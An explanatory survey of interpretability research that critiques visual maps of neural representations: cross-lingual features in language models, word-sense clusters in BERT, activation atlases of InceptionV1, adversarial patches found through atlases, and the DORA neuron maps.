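Researchers have since studied the same question in large language models, mostly with methods that don't require a map. In 2025 Anthropic asked its model Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages. The same features for smallness and for opposites were active in each language, and they activated a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. In a comparison of two models, the larger one shared a greater proportion of its features between languages.

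Shared features are hard to count. *LangFIR* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B typically has fewer than five SAE features specific to a given language. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found hundreds of neurons in the instruction-tuned version that strongly encode language, but only tens that encode the concept in the antonym task. The two papers use different units and thresholds, and neither count measures how much of the model is shared.

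Some of the overlap is also trivial, as it may have been for "10km". In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), most of the features that Hindi shared with other languages in a grammar task detected punctuation or parentheses. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that several of the most consistently shared features in its reasoning problems respond to the full stop or colon before the answer.

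Experiments that change the features are more convincing. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) found that up to half of the most informative features for a concept such as plural or past tense were the same across languages, and that changing the shared features had consistent effects. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that make a verb agree with its subject in 29 languages. The heads were similar across languages that mark agreement on the verb, and less similar for languages that don't. English resembled the first group mainly in the third person singular, where its verbs take an ending. So the sharing depends on whether two languages require the same operation.

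The shared representation might be English, since most training text is in English. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on different mixtures of five languages and scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread across the languages. A feature scores 0 if it is active in one language, 0.43 if equally active in two, and 1 if equally active in all five. In 12-layer models, including one trained without any English, the scores were highest in the middle layers. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues call this pattern a property of the architecture, but a four-layer model did not show it.

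English can still have a special role in a model trained mostly on it. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, took questions about a text that the 34-layer model Gemma 3 4B answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. They copied the activation vector at the last position of the prompt from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. Copying at layer 17 raised accuracy from 22 to 71 per cent. With a vector from a different question, accuracy was only 26 per cent, close to chance for four options. This control separates content from a general signal to do well, which the 2016 map could not do. The copied vector may carry little more than the letter of the answer, which is the same in every language, but copying also began to improve translations slightly at layer 17. When they copied vectors from translations into English, the output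 switched to English one layer earlier, at layer 16, and vectors from unrelated sentences worked just as well. The choice between other target languages came only around layer 24.

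## Word senses in BERT

To handle an ambiguous word, a network has to keep several meanings of one written form apart. Static word vectors cannot do this. BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, starts from a fixed vector for each token and revises it layer by layer, using the words on both sides. Researchers call the resulting vectors context embeddings. In BERT-base, the 12-layer version, each has 768 numbers.

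### The map of "die"

*Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) presents an interactive tool for viewing these vectors. The user types a word, and the tool finds 1,000 sentences containing it in the introductions of English Wikipedia articles. It runs them through BERT-base, takes the word's vector from a layer the user chooses, and plots the 1,000 vectors with UMAP. Every point stands for the same word, so any grouping in the vectors must come from the rest of the sentence or from the word's position in it.

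Coenen and colleagues' map of "die" has three well-separated clusters for three meanings of the word. Within one cluster, the sentences seem to be ordered by how many people die. They took such maps as suggestive evidence that BERT makes very fine distinctions between senses, and then looked for confirmation in the original high-dimensional space.

### Choosing a sense without the map

"Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT" tested a simple classifier built from SemCor, a collection of English texts in which people have marked the dictionary sense of each word. The classifier averages the context embeddings for each sense to get a centroid, then assigns a new occurrence of a word to the sense with the nearest centroid. If the word is missing from SemCor, it uses the word's most common sense. On a standard set of test texts, it scored an F1 of 71.1 (in effect the percentage of correct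 answers, because the classifier always gives one). Always choosing the most common sense scored 64.8, and ELMo, an earlier model with context-dependent vectors, scored 70.1.

The position of a vector therefore carries information about the word's sense, and this was found without a projection. But the gain over the simple baseline is far smaller than a reader of the "die" map would expect. BERT's error rate is 28.9 per cent and the baseline's is 35.2, so the vectors remove about 18 per cent of the errors.

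Part of the difference comes from the choice of word. The meanings of "die" are far apart, whereas the test includes distinctions that people also find hard, such as between "watch" meaning "look attentively" and "watch" meaning "follow with the eyes or the mind." Words missing from SemCor also shrink the gain, because both methods give the same answer for them.

A classifier can also score well on this test when there is no gap between the senses. Suppose that two equally common senses form bell curves along the line between their centroids, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the centroids are 2 apart. The classifier is then right 84 per cent of the time, even though the two curves merge into a single hump. As shown earlier, UMAP can draw wide gaps around groups that are only slightly separated. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) reports that vectors for the same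 sense of a word were, on average, hardly more similar to each other than to vectors for its other senses. Coenen and colleagues give no silhouette score or similar measure for "die", so the real width of its gaps is unknown.

If most ambiguous words formed separate clusters, an algorithm should be able to find them without labels. Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2026) tested this in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, using words from SemCor chosen to keep a natural mix of ambiguous and unambiguous words. Clustering BERT's vectors scored 70.2 to 71.1, while putting all uses of each word into one cluster scored 73.6. The measure penalises both mixing senses and splitting them, but a single cluster still scores high because one sense usually dominates. If nine of ten uses share a sense, it scores 90. The result is evidence against treating "die" as typical, though some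 words may still form clear clusters. *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021) found that clustering BERT-large's vectors worked well for words that can mean an animal or its meat, but consistently failed for words that can mean a container or its contents.

Neither Coenen and colleagues nor the later studies described here tested the scale inside the "die" cluster. One test would be to label each sentence with the number of deaths it reports and see whether a linear model can predict that number for held-out vectors. The test would also need to control for the type of article, because biographies usually report one death and articles about battles report many, so the apparent scale could be a difference in subject matter.

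### A subspace for meaning

Coenen and colleagues had also found grammatical information in the positions of BERT's vectors, and they proposed that grammar and meaning occupy separate subspaces, or sets of directions. To look for the meaning subspace, they trained a matrix, called a probe, to convert each 768-number vector into a shorter one, so that vectors for the same sense of a word became more similar and vectors for different senses less similar. They then repeated the disambiguation test with the shorter vectors. As a control, they used random matrices of the same shape.

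| Dimensions kept | Trained probe | Random probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 71.26 | 70.74 | 0.52 |
| 512 | 71.52 | 70.51 | 1.01 |
| 256 | 71.29 | 69.92 | 1.37 |
| 128 | 71.21 | 69.56 | 1.65 |
| 64 | 70.19 | 68.00 | 2.19 |
| 32 | 68.01 | 64.62 | 3.39 |
| 16 | 65.34 | 61.01 | 4.33 |

At 128 dimensions, a sixth of the full size, the trained probe does as well as the full vectors. A random probe of that size still keeps about three quarters of BERT's gain over always choosing the most frequent sense, because random projections preserve angles fairly well. With m dimensions, the typical error in a cosine similarity is at most about 1/√m, or 0.09 for 128 dimensions. Almost any 128 directions would therefore keep most of the gain, so the trained probe's score doesn't by itself show that BERT stores information about senses in a special sixth of its dimensions.

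The smaller probes give better evidence for a special subspace. At 32 dimensions, the random probe falls just below the most-frequent-sense baseline, while the trained probe stays 3.2 points above it. Some directions are therefore more useful than others for telling senses apart, but reducing the vectors this far lowers the trained probe's score by about 3 points.

Coenen and colleagues conjectured that meaning and grammar occupy perpendicular subspaces, but the evidence for this is weaker. They multiplied their sense probe by an earlier probe for grammar and found that the singular values of the product (the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its main axes) fell to zero faster than those of either probe. That would also happen if the two probes were identical, because multiplying a matrix by its own transpose squares its singular values, which shrinks the small ones relative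 to the large ones.

### Joining two sentences

If context determines where a word's vector lies, changing the context should move the vector. Coenen and colleagues tested this with 25,096 pairs of SemCor sentences that use the same word in different senses. In one pair, a man "went to London" and another "went prone on his stomach". For each occurrence of the word, they divided its vector's similarity to the centroid of its own sense by its similarity to the centroid of the other sense. They then joined the two sentences with "and" and measured the ratio again.

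In the last layer, the average ratio fell from 1.43 to 1.28, and the share of words closer to the wrong centroid rose from 2.43 to 8.23 per cent. Adding a random sentence left the ratios unchanged, so the extra length was not the cause. Coenen and colleagues conclude that a token absorbs meaning from neighbouring tokens, even those in an unrelated sentence.

This is stronger evidence than the map because the researchers changed the context and measured the effect in all 768 dimensions. The random sentence is an imperfect control, though, since it lacks both the other sense and a second copy of the word. A sentence with the same word in the same sense would separate the two explanations. The error rate of 2.43 per cent is not comparable with the 28.9 per cent in the disambiguation test, because here there were only two senses to choose from and the centroids included the sentences being tested.

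### Neighbours that share a topic

Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019), in *Does BERT Make Any Sense?*, compared BERT with ELMo and Flair, another model with context-dependent vectors. They drew t-SNE maps of "bank" for all three models and coloured the points by sense. They also assigned each word the sense of its nearest labelled example, measured by cosine distance in the original space.

| Model | Senses of "bank" on the t-SNE map | F1, Senseval-2 | F1, Senseval-3 |
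|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent sense | – | 54.8 | 59.0 |
| Flair | Mostly scattered | 65.3 | 68.8 |
| ELMo | Slightly separated | 67.6 | 70.7 |
| BERT | Some clear clusters | 76.1 | 78.6 |

The maps rank the models in the same order as the scores, but they make the differences look absolute. Wiedemann and colleagues write that ELMo and Flair do not seem able to place senses in distinct regions. Yet Flair, whose map shows hardly any clusters, beats the baseline by about 10 points on both tests. Its vectors do contain information about senses that a reader of the map would miss. (The map shows one word, while the tests cover 233 and 57 words, so "bank" may be an unusually hard case for Flair.)

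BERT's gain of about 20 points is much larger than the 6.3 points Coenen and colleagues found. The tests with the larger gain concentrate on ambiguous words and have more training examples, averaging 11 and 33 per sense, compared with about 7 in SemCor. Wiedemann and colleagues also used the larger BERT and combined its last four layers. How well BERT seems to separate senses therefore depends a good deal on the words and examples. *BERT Has Uncommon Sense* (2021) reports that models also differ in how well they capture rare senses, in ways their design does not easily explain.

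Wiedemann and colleagues' errors show that a shared setting or topic can also bring vectors together. A sentence about a marine sheltering behind a grass bank was closest to one about guns along a river bank, although other examples contained the words "grass bank", because the shared military setting outweighed the sense. A sentence about people who "balloon" as a hobby was closest to one about a balloon going up, which has the same topic but uses the word as a noun. When the researchers allowed only neighbours with the same part of speech, the score on one test rose from 73.6 to 79.3.

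Some of these errors may be in the labels. Two sentences about property companies both mention a "land bank", apparently meaning a stock of land, but one is labelled "financial institution". Their vectors are close together, which is arguably correct. A cluster on a map of "bank" can therefore represent a topic, a grammatical role or a sense, and readers cannot always tell which from the colours.

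### A few coordinates that dominate the distances

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that a single fixed vector explains, on average, less than 5 per cent of the variance in a word's contextual embeddings. Context therefore matters, but it includes much more than word sense. Ethayarajh also found that the vectors in every layer are anisotropic, meaning that they point more in some directions than others, as skip-gram vectors do.

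Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced this to a few coordinates. Cosine similarity is a sum of one term per coordinate, so they could measure how much each coordinate contributed. In BERT's eleventh layer, random pairs of tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, and one coordinate out of 768 accounted for 88 per cent of it. When they removed that coordinate, the new similarities explained less than 5 per cent of the variance in the old ones. In word2vec, removing the top coordinate made almost no difference.

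A coordinate that is large but constant, like the offset shared by skip-gram vectors, cancels out of the distances between vectors, so it would do little harm to a map. One that varies widely can change which points are neighbours. For example, take u = (10, 1, 0), v = (4, 1, 0) and w = (10, 0, 1). In the last two coordinates, u and v are identical and u and w are perpendicular, but u is 6 away from v and only 1.4 away from w. UMAP would connect u to w because of the distance measure, not because of an error in the projection.

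In the models that Timkey and van Schijndel studied, the coordinates that dominated similarity scores often responded to full stops or to the first position in the input. Removing them barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet, though the mismatch between their effects on similarity and on predictions was smaller in BERT. Standardising every coordinate to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 brought similarity scores closer to human ratings in all but BERT's early layers. Coenen and colleagues do not mention standardising their data. It is uncertain how much this would change their maps, because Timkey and van Schijndel compared random tokens, and the same coordinates may vary less among 1,000 uses of one word.

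### Patterns that change with the text

Every sentence behind the "die" map came from Wikipedia. Two years later, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), including Coenen and Reif, showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how much the choice of text can matter. They ran sentences from four collections through BERT and looked at the ten from each that activated a given neuron most strongly. For neuron 221 in the last layer, questions from the website Quora suggested that the neuron responded to the meaning of songs. Wikipedia passages suggested that it responded to historical events, or to sentences that begin with a date. Sentences from novels suggested neither.

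They examined 25 neurons and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. Random directions seemed meaningful just as often as neurons did. Two annotators both saw a pattern for 80 per cent of the neurons and 82 per cent of the random directions, but for only 14 per cent of randomly chosen sets of sentences.

A UMAP map of 624,712 sentences, with one vector per sentence, helped to explain the illusion. The four collections formed distinct clusters. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a linear classifier also separated them with high accuracy in the original space, so the separation was real and the projection had not caused the misreadings. Each collection covers its own region, and the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to resemble each other because they are close neighbours. The study concerns whole sentences, but it gives a reason to repeat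 the "die" map with novels or news before attributing the map's fine structure to BERT in general.

### Showing the distortion beside the map

Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues (2025) built *LayerFlow*, a tool that displays such checks next to the picture. It places maps of successive layers side by side and links each word's positions across them. Users can outline clusters computed in the original space, draw lines to each point's true nearest neighbours, and colour points by how badly the map distorts their surroundings. They can also compare tables of distances before and after projection.

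A computational linguist tried the tool on three ambiguous words in BERT. For "strike", a version of UMAP showed three groups that largely matched the original neighbourhoods, whereas PCA often separated true neighbours. For "post", the early layers had almost no groups in the original space, but UMAP turned small differences into distinct clusters and placed many points near others that were not their original neighbours. The tool's warnings could also mislead, as with "cell", where UMAP got a poor score because the tool's clustering algorithm had merged three senses that were separate on the map. The linguist concluded that judging a map requires several indicators. This was a demonstration with one main user, so it does not show that the tool prevents wrong readings.

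Other papers now take their measurements without using the picture. *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement* (2026) clusters uses of "run" before drawing them, because two dimensions may not preserve the true neighbours. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) computes silhouette scores from the full vectors, for two subject areas at a time, and uses PCA maps only as illustrations. It presents the method without results. The gaps between the "die" clusters have not yet had this kind of test.

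### Newer models

Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, tested 20 nouns with clearly different senses in RoBERTa and ModernBERT, two successors to BERT. They measured how often two uses with the same sense were more similar than two with different senses, where chance is 50 per cent. With cosine similarity, the figure was 76 to 89 per cent in each model's best layer and 74 to 82 per cent in its last. The senses are well separated on average but overlap considerably.

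They also used a method that does not depend on distances. They trained the model on a single sentence to replace a word such as "duck" with the nonsense word "glam", then measured how far the change spread to other sentences. It spread mainly to uses with the same sense, with figures of 81 to 87 per cent. The figures for untrained networks were 50 to 56 per cent, so the distinction comes from training. Coenen and colleagues did not compare their results with untrained networks.

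*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compared three models that generate text: GPT-2, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B. In Qwen, the median cosine distance between two uses of an ambiguous word rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle layers and fell to 0.42 in the late ones, but the next-word predictions differed most in the late layers. When the researchers copied a late-layer vector from one sentence into the other, about 95 per cent of the top ten predictions matched those of the sentence it came from. A map of a late layer could therefore make two uses look alike even though the model predicts different words after them.

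It is less certain that these distances measure sense. Such models read from left to right, and Rozner and Shain point out that the words that settle a meaning often come later. In "The bank of the river was muddy", one of Scott and colleagues' examples, the vector at "bank" can contain nothing about the river. Their control, which compared the same words in reordered sentences, gave much smaller distances in Llama, so word order alone does not explain the result. But the ambiguous words also had different words before them, and that difference alone could separate the sentences on a map of their vectors.

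## Activation atlases of an image classifier

A dot on a map of a hidden layer doesn't show what the network responded to. Karpathy's maps replaced the dots with photographs, but the network may have responded to only a small part of each one. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues instead generated synthetic images from the activation vectors. They studied InceptionV1, a classifier that won the 2014 ImageNet competition.

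### From a million photographs to a page of icons

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it runs the same neurons on many overlapping patches of an image. Its middle layer mixed4c has 512 neurons and 14 × 14 positions (Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues, *TopoAct*, 2019), so a single photograph produces 196 activation vectors there. Carter and colleagues ran a million random training photographs through the network and kept one vector from each, at a random position away from the edges. Each vector represents part of a photograph, such as an ear or a stretch of sand.

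UMAP then arranges the million vectors on a plane. Carter and colleagues drew a grid over this layout and averaged the original vectors of the points in each cell. UMAP therefore determines which vectors are averaged together, as well as where each average appears. *Simple Activation Atlas*, a notebook on notebook.community that reproduces the method, runs UMAP on 100,000 vectors with cosine distance, an n_neighbors of 20 and a min_dist of 0.01.

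The next step, feature visualisation, turns each average vector v into a picture, or icon. It starts from random noise and gradually changes the pixels so that the network's activation vector h at a chosen position scores higher on

(h·v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ = (h·v) × cosⁿ(h, v)

The simpler objective h·v can be large even when most of h points away from v. For v = (1, 0), the vector (2, 0) has a product of 2 and a cosine of 1, while (3, 4) has a larger product, 3, even though it is 53 degrees off and its cosine is only 0.6. Multiplying each product by its cosine to the power n = 4, the value used in the notebook, gives scores of 2 and 0.39, so the vector that points the same way as v now scores higher.

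The objective does not require h to have the same length as v, and doubling h doubles the score. An icon is therefore an exaggerated image that drives the network as hard as possible in the average direction, not a typical patch from the cell. Small random shifts, rotations and changes of scale during the optimisation keep the icon from depending on an exact pattern of pixels. Carter and colleagues also "whiten" the activation space, which gives less weight to directions in which activations are large across the whole sample. They found that this can improve the icons but do not fully understand why.

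Each cell also gets a class label. For every activation vector, Carter and colleagues estimate how much it contributed to the network's score for each class c, before the network converts the scores into probabilities:

attribution(c) = h · ∇ₕ score(c)

The gradient ∇ₕ score(c) gives the rate at which the class score rises as each neuron's activation increases. If two neurons have activations of 2 and 1 and rates of 0.5 and −0.2, the attribution is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) = 0.8. Each cell's label is the class with the highest average attribution in that cell. The attribution is a linear approximation, except in mixed5b, the last layer before the output, where the class scores are linear in the activations. In early layers, the effect of a patch depends heavily on the rest of the image, so the averages are small and the top labels are fairly arbitrary.

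In the atlas of mixed4c, Carter and colleagues found animal heads in one corner, and below them fur, legs, bare ground, beaches and water. Text, people and round fruit filled other areas. ImageNet has few classes for people, so the labels in that area are for things people wear or use, such as "bow tie" and "hammer". The labels are a partial check on the icons, because calculating the labels involves no synthetic image. Where an icon looks like round fruit and the labels are "lemon", "orange" and "fig", the two methods give the same reading of the cell. This does not test whether the cell belongs next to its neighbours, and both methods start from the vectors that UMAP grouped together.

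### When a cell mixes two things

If a cell holds equal numbers of two perpendicular unit vectors, (1, 0) for fur and (0, 1) for water, their mean is (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them. No vector in the cell points in the mean's direction, but the optimisation still searches for an image whose activation does, and the result may be a furry lake that matches nothing in the sample. With ten perpendicular kinds of vector in equal numbers, the cosine drops to 0.32.

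The average cosine between a cell's mean and its members would measure how serious this is. For vectors of length 1, it equals the length of the mean. It is 0.71 in the example and close to 1 in a uniform cell. It should be compared with the value for cells filled at random, because activations in this network are never negative and so even unrelated vectors usually have some positive similarity. Carter and colleagues report no such figure.

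The problem affects one of Carter and colleagues' more interesting observations. In mixed4c, sand and water have separate icons, which both support the class "sandbar". In mixed5b, one icon seems to combine the two, which they interpret as a new concept made from old ones. A cell containing some sand vectors and some water vectors could also produce a similar icon. Their interpretation is plausible, since positions in later layers take in more of the photograph, but confirming it would require looking at the individual vectors in that cell.

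Rathore and colleagues point out that averaging on the map can introduce errors, because the map distorts neighbourhoods. Their tool instead groups activation vectors in the original space. They sorted 300,000 vectors from InceptionV1 into 70 overlapping ranges by length, searched for dense clusters within each range, and linked clusters that shared vectors. In mixed4c, one cluster of 381 vectors led to two branches, one with animal legs and the other with human faces. The cluster itself included pictures of rugby players and elephants that contained both. When Rathore and colleagues highlighted the same vectors on UMAP and t-SNE maps of the layer, the points were scattered across the whole map.

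They then applied PCA to about 86,000 vectors from the surrounding region, where the two branches stood apart from the rest, and concluded that the split was not spurious. This check is somewhat lenient because they had selected the branches for their density in the original space. Vector length may also explain part of the disagreement with UMAP, since it organises their clusters but has no effect on an atlas based on cosine distance. Still, an atlas would spread these vectors over many cells and average them with others, so a reader would be unlikely to notice the branches.

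### A baseball beside a whale

Carter and colleagues tested some of their readings of class atlases by changing the network's input. A class atlas includes only vectors that support a chosen class. They usually arranged these vectors with t-SNE, which gave better results than UMAP, perhaps because the data were sparser. To compare two classes, they plotted the difference between each vector's attributions to the two classes horizontally and used t-SNE only for the vertical arrangement.

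In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", an icon on the shark side resembled the red stitching on a baseball, and its strongest attribution was to "baseball". Carter and colleagues suspected that the network used the same detector for the stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the top class changed to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball". Carter (2019) describes the confusion as a shortcut by the model in a Google blog post.

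Other comparisons suggested similar patches. One icon for "scuba diver" looked round and metallic and had a strong attribution to "steam locomotive", apparently because the network used the same detector for air tanks and steam locomotives. Noodles helped distinguish "wok" from "frying pan", but a patch of noodles lowered the "frying pan" score less than the other patches had lowered the scores for their original classes. Carter and colleagues explain that the effect was weaker because the noodle icons lay closer to the middle of the horizontal axis.

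For a larger test, they ran sets of ten patches on 1,000 training images of the class they wanted to change. The patches changed the classification to the target class in about 40% of images. When they could choose the best of the four corners and the most effective size for each image, the rate rose to about 50%. Trying several placements and sizes per image inevitably raises the rate somewhat, so the first figure is the better measure of a patch's ordinary effect. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to make sure that it did not work only by covering up evidence for the original class. Photographs of unrelated objects would have been a stricter comparison, because noise does not control for the effect of pasting in any conspicuous object.

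Carter and colleagues did not find a patch to try for every pair of classes, and not every icon led to an effective patch. They tested only one model. Patches optimised by computer to fool a classifier work far more reliably, and the researchers expected a systematic search to do better than inspecting an atlas.

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, carried out such a search on another ImageNet classifier, ResNet18. For each pair of classes, they generated synthetic patches that caused the desired mistake. They then searched 265,457 natural images for the ones with the most similar activations in the network's second-to-last layer, and tested the best 300. Without an atlas or a person guiding the search, they found working patches for all nine earlier ImageNet examples they knew of, three of them from Carter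 and colleagues. In most cases the patches had features similar to the originals.

Casper and colleagues also found that pasted patches work much better between related classes. When they tried to make the network mistake clothing for vehicles and other traffic objects, only one of 1,000 natural patches succeeded on at least half the images. All three pairs above are closely related, so the rate of 2 in 5 probably overstates how easily a pasted object can make the network confuse an arbitrary pair of classes.

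The patch experiments are good evidence that the network confuses certain visual features, but much weaker evidence that the map is accurate. The horizontal axis that separated the shark icons from the whale icons was an attribution computed from the network, without t-SNE. Even a badly distorted vertical arrangement could have led researchers to try the same baseball patch.

### Paths and peninsulas

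Two other readings depend more on how the full atlas is arranged. Carter and colleagues traced curved paths across the atlas of mixed4c along which the icons seemed to change gradually. One path went from a single person to a crowd, and another went from water to a beach to rocky cliffs. Others seemed to follow the number and size of fruits or the blurriness of plants. The researchers warn that they drew these paths on the finished map and do not know how the paths run in the original space.

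Averaging can make a path look smooth even when the network represents only two distinct things. In the earlier example of perpendicular vectors for fur and water, if the share of fur falls from 100 per cent to 75, 50, 25 and 0 across five cells, the cosine between each cell's mean and the fur vector is 1, 0.95, 0.71, 0.32 and 0. The icons may therefore change gradually from fur to water, even though every vector in the sample is one or the other.

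Researchers could check whether a linear model predicts the number of people in new photographs, as suggested earlier for the deaths in the "die" cluster. To test the path from one person to a crowd, they could compare the spread of vectors inside each cell with the change from cell to cell. Carter and colleagues report neither measurement.

Carter and colleagues' other reading was that the network's concepts become more specific from layer to layer. On the atlas of mixed4a, they saw a vague area of mammals. By mixed4b, animals and people had separated, with fruit and food between them, and by mixed4c the areas had sharpened into small "peninsulas". They saw this refinement continue through mixed4d and mixed4e.

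A classifier's later layers can be expected to separate its classes better than its earlier ones, and Rathore and colleagues found a related pattern without UMAP. In a different network, trained on small photographs, their clusters of horses and deer split clearly into two branches only in the last layer. The shape of a peninsula is harder to interpret, because the gaps on a UMAP map depend partly on the algorithm and each atlas comes from a separate run. Sharper outlines could therefore reflect a different arrangement as well as better separation. Silhouette scores for the same labelled patches, calculated in each layer's original space, would measure the change directly.

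### How far the icons can be trusted

Even if every cell were uniform, readers would still depend on the icons to know what the network responds to. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether InceptionV1 processes such optimised images the same way it processes natural photographs. They generated an image for each output class, recorded which neurons it activated in every layer, and compared the pattern with those from real photographs. On their scale, 1 is the average similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

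Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the synthetic images scored close to 0. In the neurons it activated, the synthetic cat was no more like a photograph of a cat than a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza was. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

They also showed that icons can be unrelated to a network's normal behaviour. They inserted a small circuit into InceptionV1 that detects whether an input is a photograph or a synthetic image. The circuit passes on the normal response to photographs but substitutes a different one during feature visualisation. The icons for the output units could then be made to show anything, including the Mona Lisa, while accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. There is no need, though, to suspect such a circuit in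 an ordinary network.

Feature visualisation looks for the input that activates a unit most. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for an arbitrary neural network, knowing which inputs activate a unit most and least does not guarantee a better prediction of its activation on other inputs than guessing the midpoint. If the activation ranges from 0 to 1, the prediction could still be off by as much as 0.5. Real units may be more regular than this worst case, but an icon alone cannot show that they are.

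These results apply only partly to atlases. Geirhos and colleagues optimised images for single output units, whereas an atlas icon has to match the direction of a whole vector in a chosen layer, which is a stricter requirement and can be measured. An icon for mixed4c could still produce the right direction in that layer while activating different neurons in earlier layers than a photograph would. Running the icons back through the network and comparing them with the photographs from their cells would show how much of the criticism applies. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it, and always showing natural examples alongside.

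### Settings, grids and comparisons between networks

Carter and colleagues acknowledge that an atlas can be very sensitive to the settings of the projection, and that UMAP and t-SNE may give different results. The size of the grid cells also affects the atlas, much as bar width affects a histogram. Larger cells mix more kinds of vector, while smaller ones produce more icons, each based on less data. The notebook spreads 100,000 vectors over 400 cells, an average of 250 per cell, and halving the width and height of the cells would reduce that average to about 62.

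The code also treats unusual vectors in ways that readers cannot see. The version on notebook.community moves the most remote points of the layout to its edge before drawing the grid, and omits any cell with ten or fewer points. Both steps make the page tidier, but a rare response of the network may be averaged with others or left out. An atlas also contains only what the chosen photographs activate. Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 vectors were often enough to cover their data, but more vectors from the same photographs cannot reveal a response that none of them triggers.

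Carter and colleagues considered a more direct way of grouping the vectors. The k-means algorithm divides vectors into k groups in the original space so that each lies close to its group's average, which a grid on a UMAP map does not guarantee. They tried k-means, a version based on angles, and DBSCAN, which searches for dense regions, but rejected all three because the icons looked "subjectively worse and less interpretable". A grid also lets viewers zoom in without rearranging the page. These are sensible reasons for designing an interactive picture, but because the method was chosen partly for its clear icons, their clarity is not independent evidence that the network's concepts are equally clear.

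Similar features appear in unrelated places on the atlases of different layers, because nothing aligns the layouts. Carter and colleagues say the same problem makes it hard to learn anything by comparing the atlases of two slightly different models. In *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019) still made such comparisons, but followed them with a test that didn't use a map. They trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, one with 20 neurons in its last hidden layer and the other with 2,048. Both identified 99.0 per cent of digits correctly. The wide network's atlas had extra groups within the digits, such as 4s with a closed top and 7s with a crossing line. When some training images were shifted sideways, its atlas formed rings on which a digit's position corresponded to how far it had been shifted.

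Gilboa and Gur-Ari predicted from these pictures that wide networks keep information they do not need for the task they are trained on. To test this, they trained networks to recognise the shift, froze them, and fitted a linear classifier to the last hidden layer to recognise the digit. Wider networks did much better at recognising the digit, although they were no better at recognising the shift. Gilboa and Gur-Ari got a similar result with photographs by training networks on three broad categories and then testing them on the finer classes within those categories.

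Part of the explanation is that the digit images have 784 pixels, and a layer with fewer neurons has to discard some of them. Accuracy rose quickly up to a width of 784, where it matched that of a linear classifier on the raw pixels, and more slowly after that. Only the later rise suggests that the wide networks had learned something more useful than the pixels. The experiment supports the general prediction, but it does not show that the rings or subgroups have the shapes seen on the maps.

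### Maps of neurons in DORA

An atlas can also have one point for each neuron, as later maps have one for each feature of a sparse autoencoder. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, drew such "representation atlases" to look for neurons that had learned something undesirable. They based the distance between neurons on the inputs that activate each one most, which can be natural images or synthetic ones made by feature visualisation.

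For neuron i, they take several of these inputs and record the average response of every neuron in the layer. This gives a vector rᵢ with one number per neuron. The distance between neurons i and j is

d(i, j) = √( (1 − cos(rᵢ, rⱼ)) / 2 )

The distance between two neurons is 0 if each one's strongest inputs produce the same pattern of responses across the whole layer, 0.71 if the patterns are perpendicular and 1 if they are opposite. UMAP then draws the map from the table of distances. An ordinary activation atlas instead compares patches by the neurons they activate.

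On the map of ResNet18's 1,000 output units, classes from the same broad category lay together. To test whether the distances between units also matched human categories, Bykov and colleagues correlated them with distances between the class names in WordNet, a dictionary arranged as a hierarchy, and in word2vec. With natural images, the average correlation over eight ImageNet models was 0.50, compared with 0.43 for a distance based on the correlation of two units' activations. With synthetic images, the average for their distance was 0.40. The distances therefore also group classes by meaning, but only moderately.

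Bykov and colleagues also searched for unusual neurons in the table of distances rather than on the map, which avoids UMAP's tendency to hide outliers. In ResNet18's second-last layer, they found neuron 154, whose synthetic images resembled Chinese characters. ImageNet has no class for such writing, but some of its photographs have Chinese watermarks. The researchers added random characters to ordinary images and measured how well each neuron distinguished the altered images from the originals. A random watermarked image activated neuron 154 more than a random plain one 94 per cent of the time. Its nearest neighbours by the new distance were also sensitive to the characters, and together they formed a cluster on the atlas.

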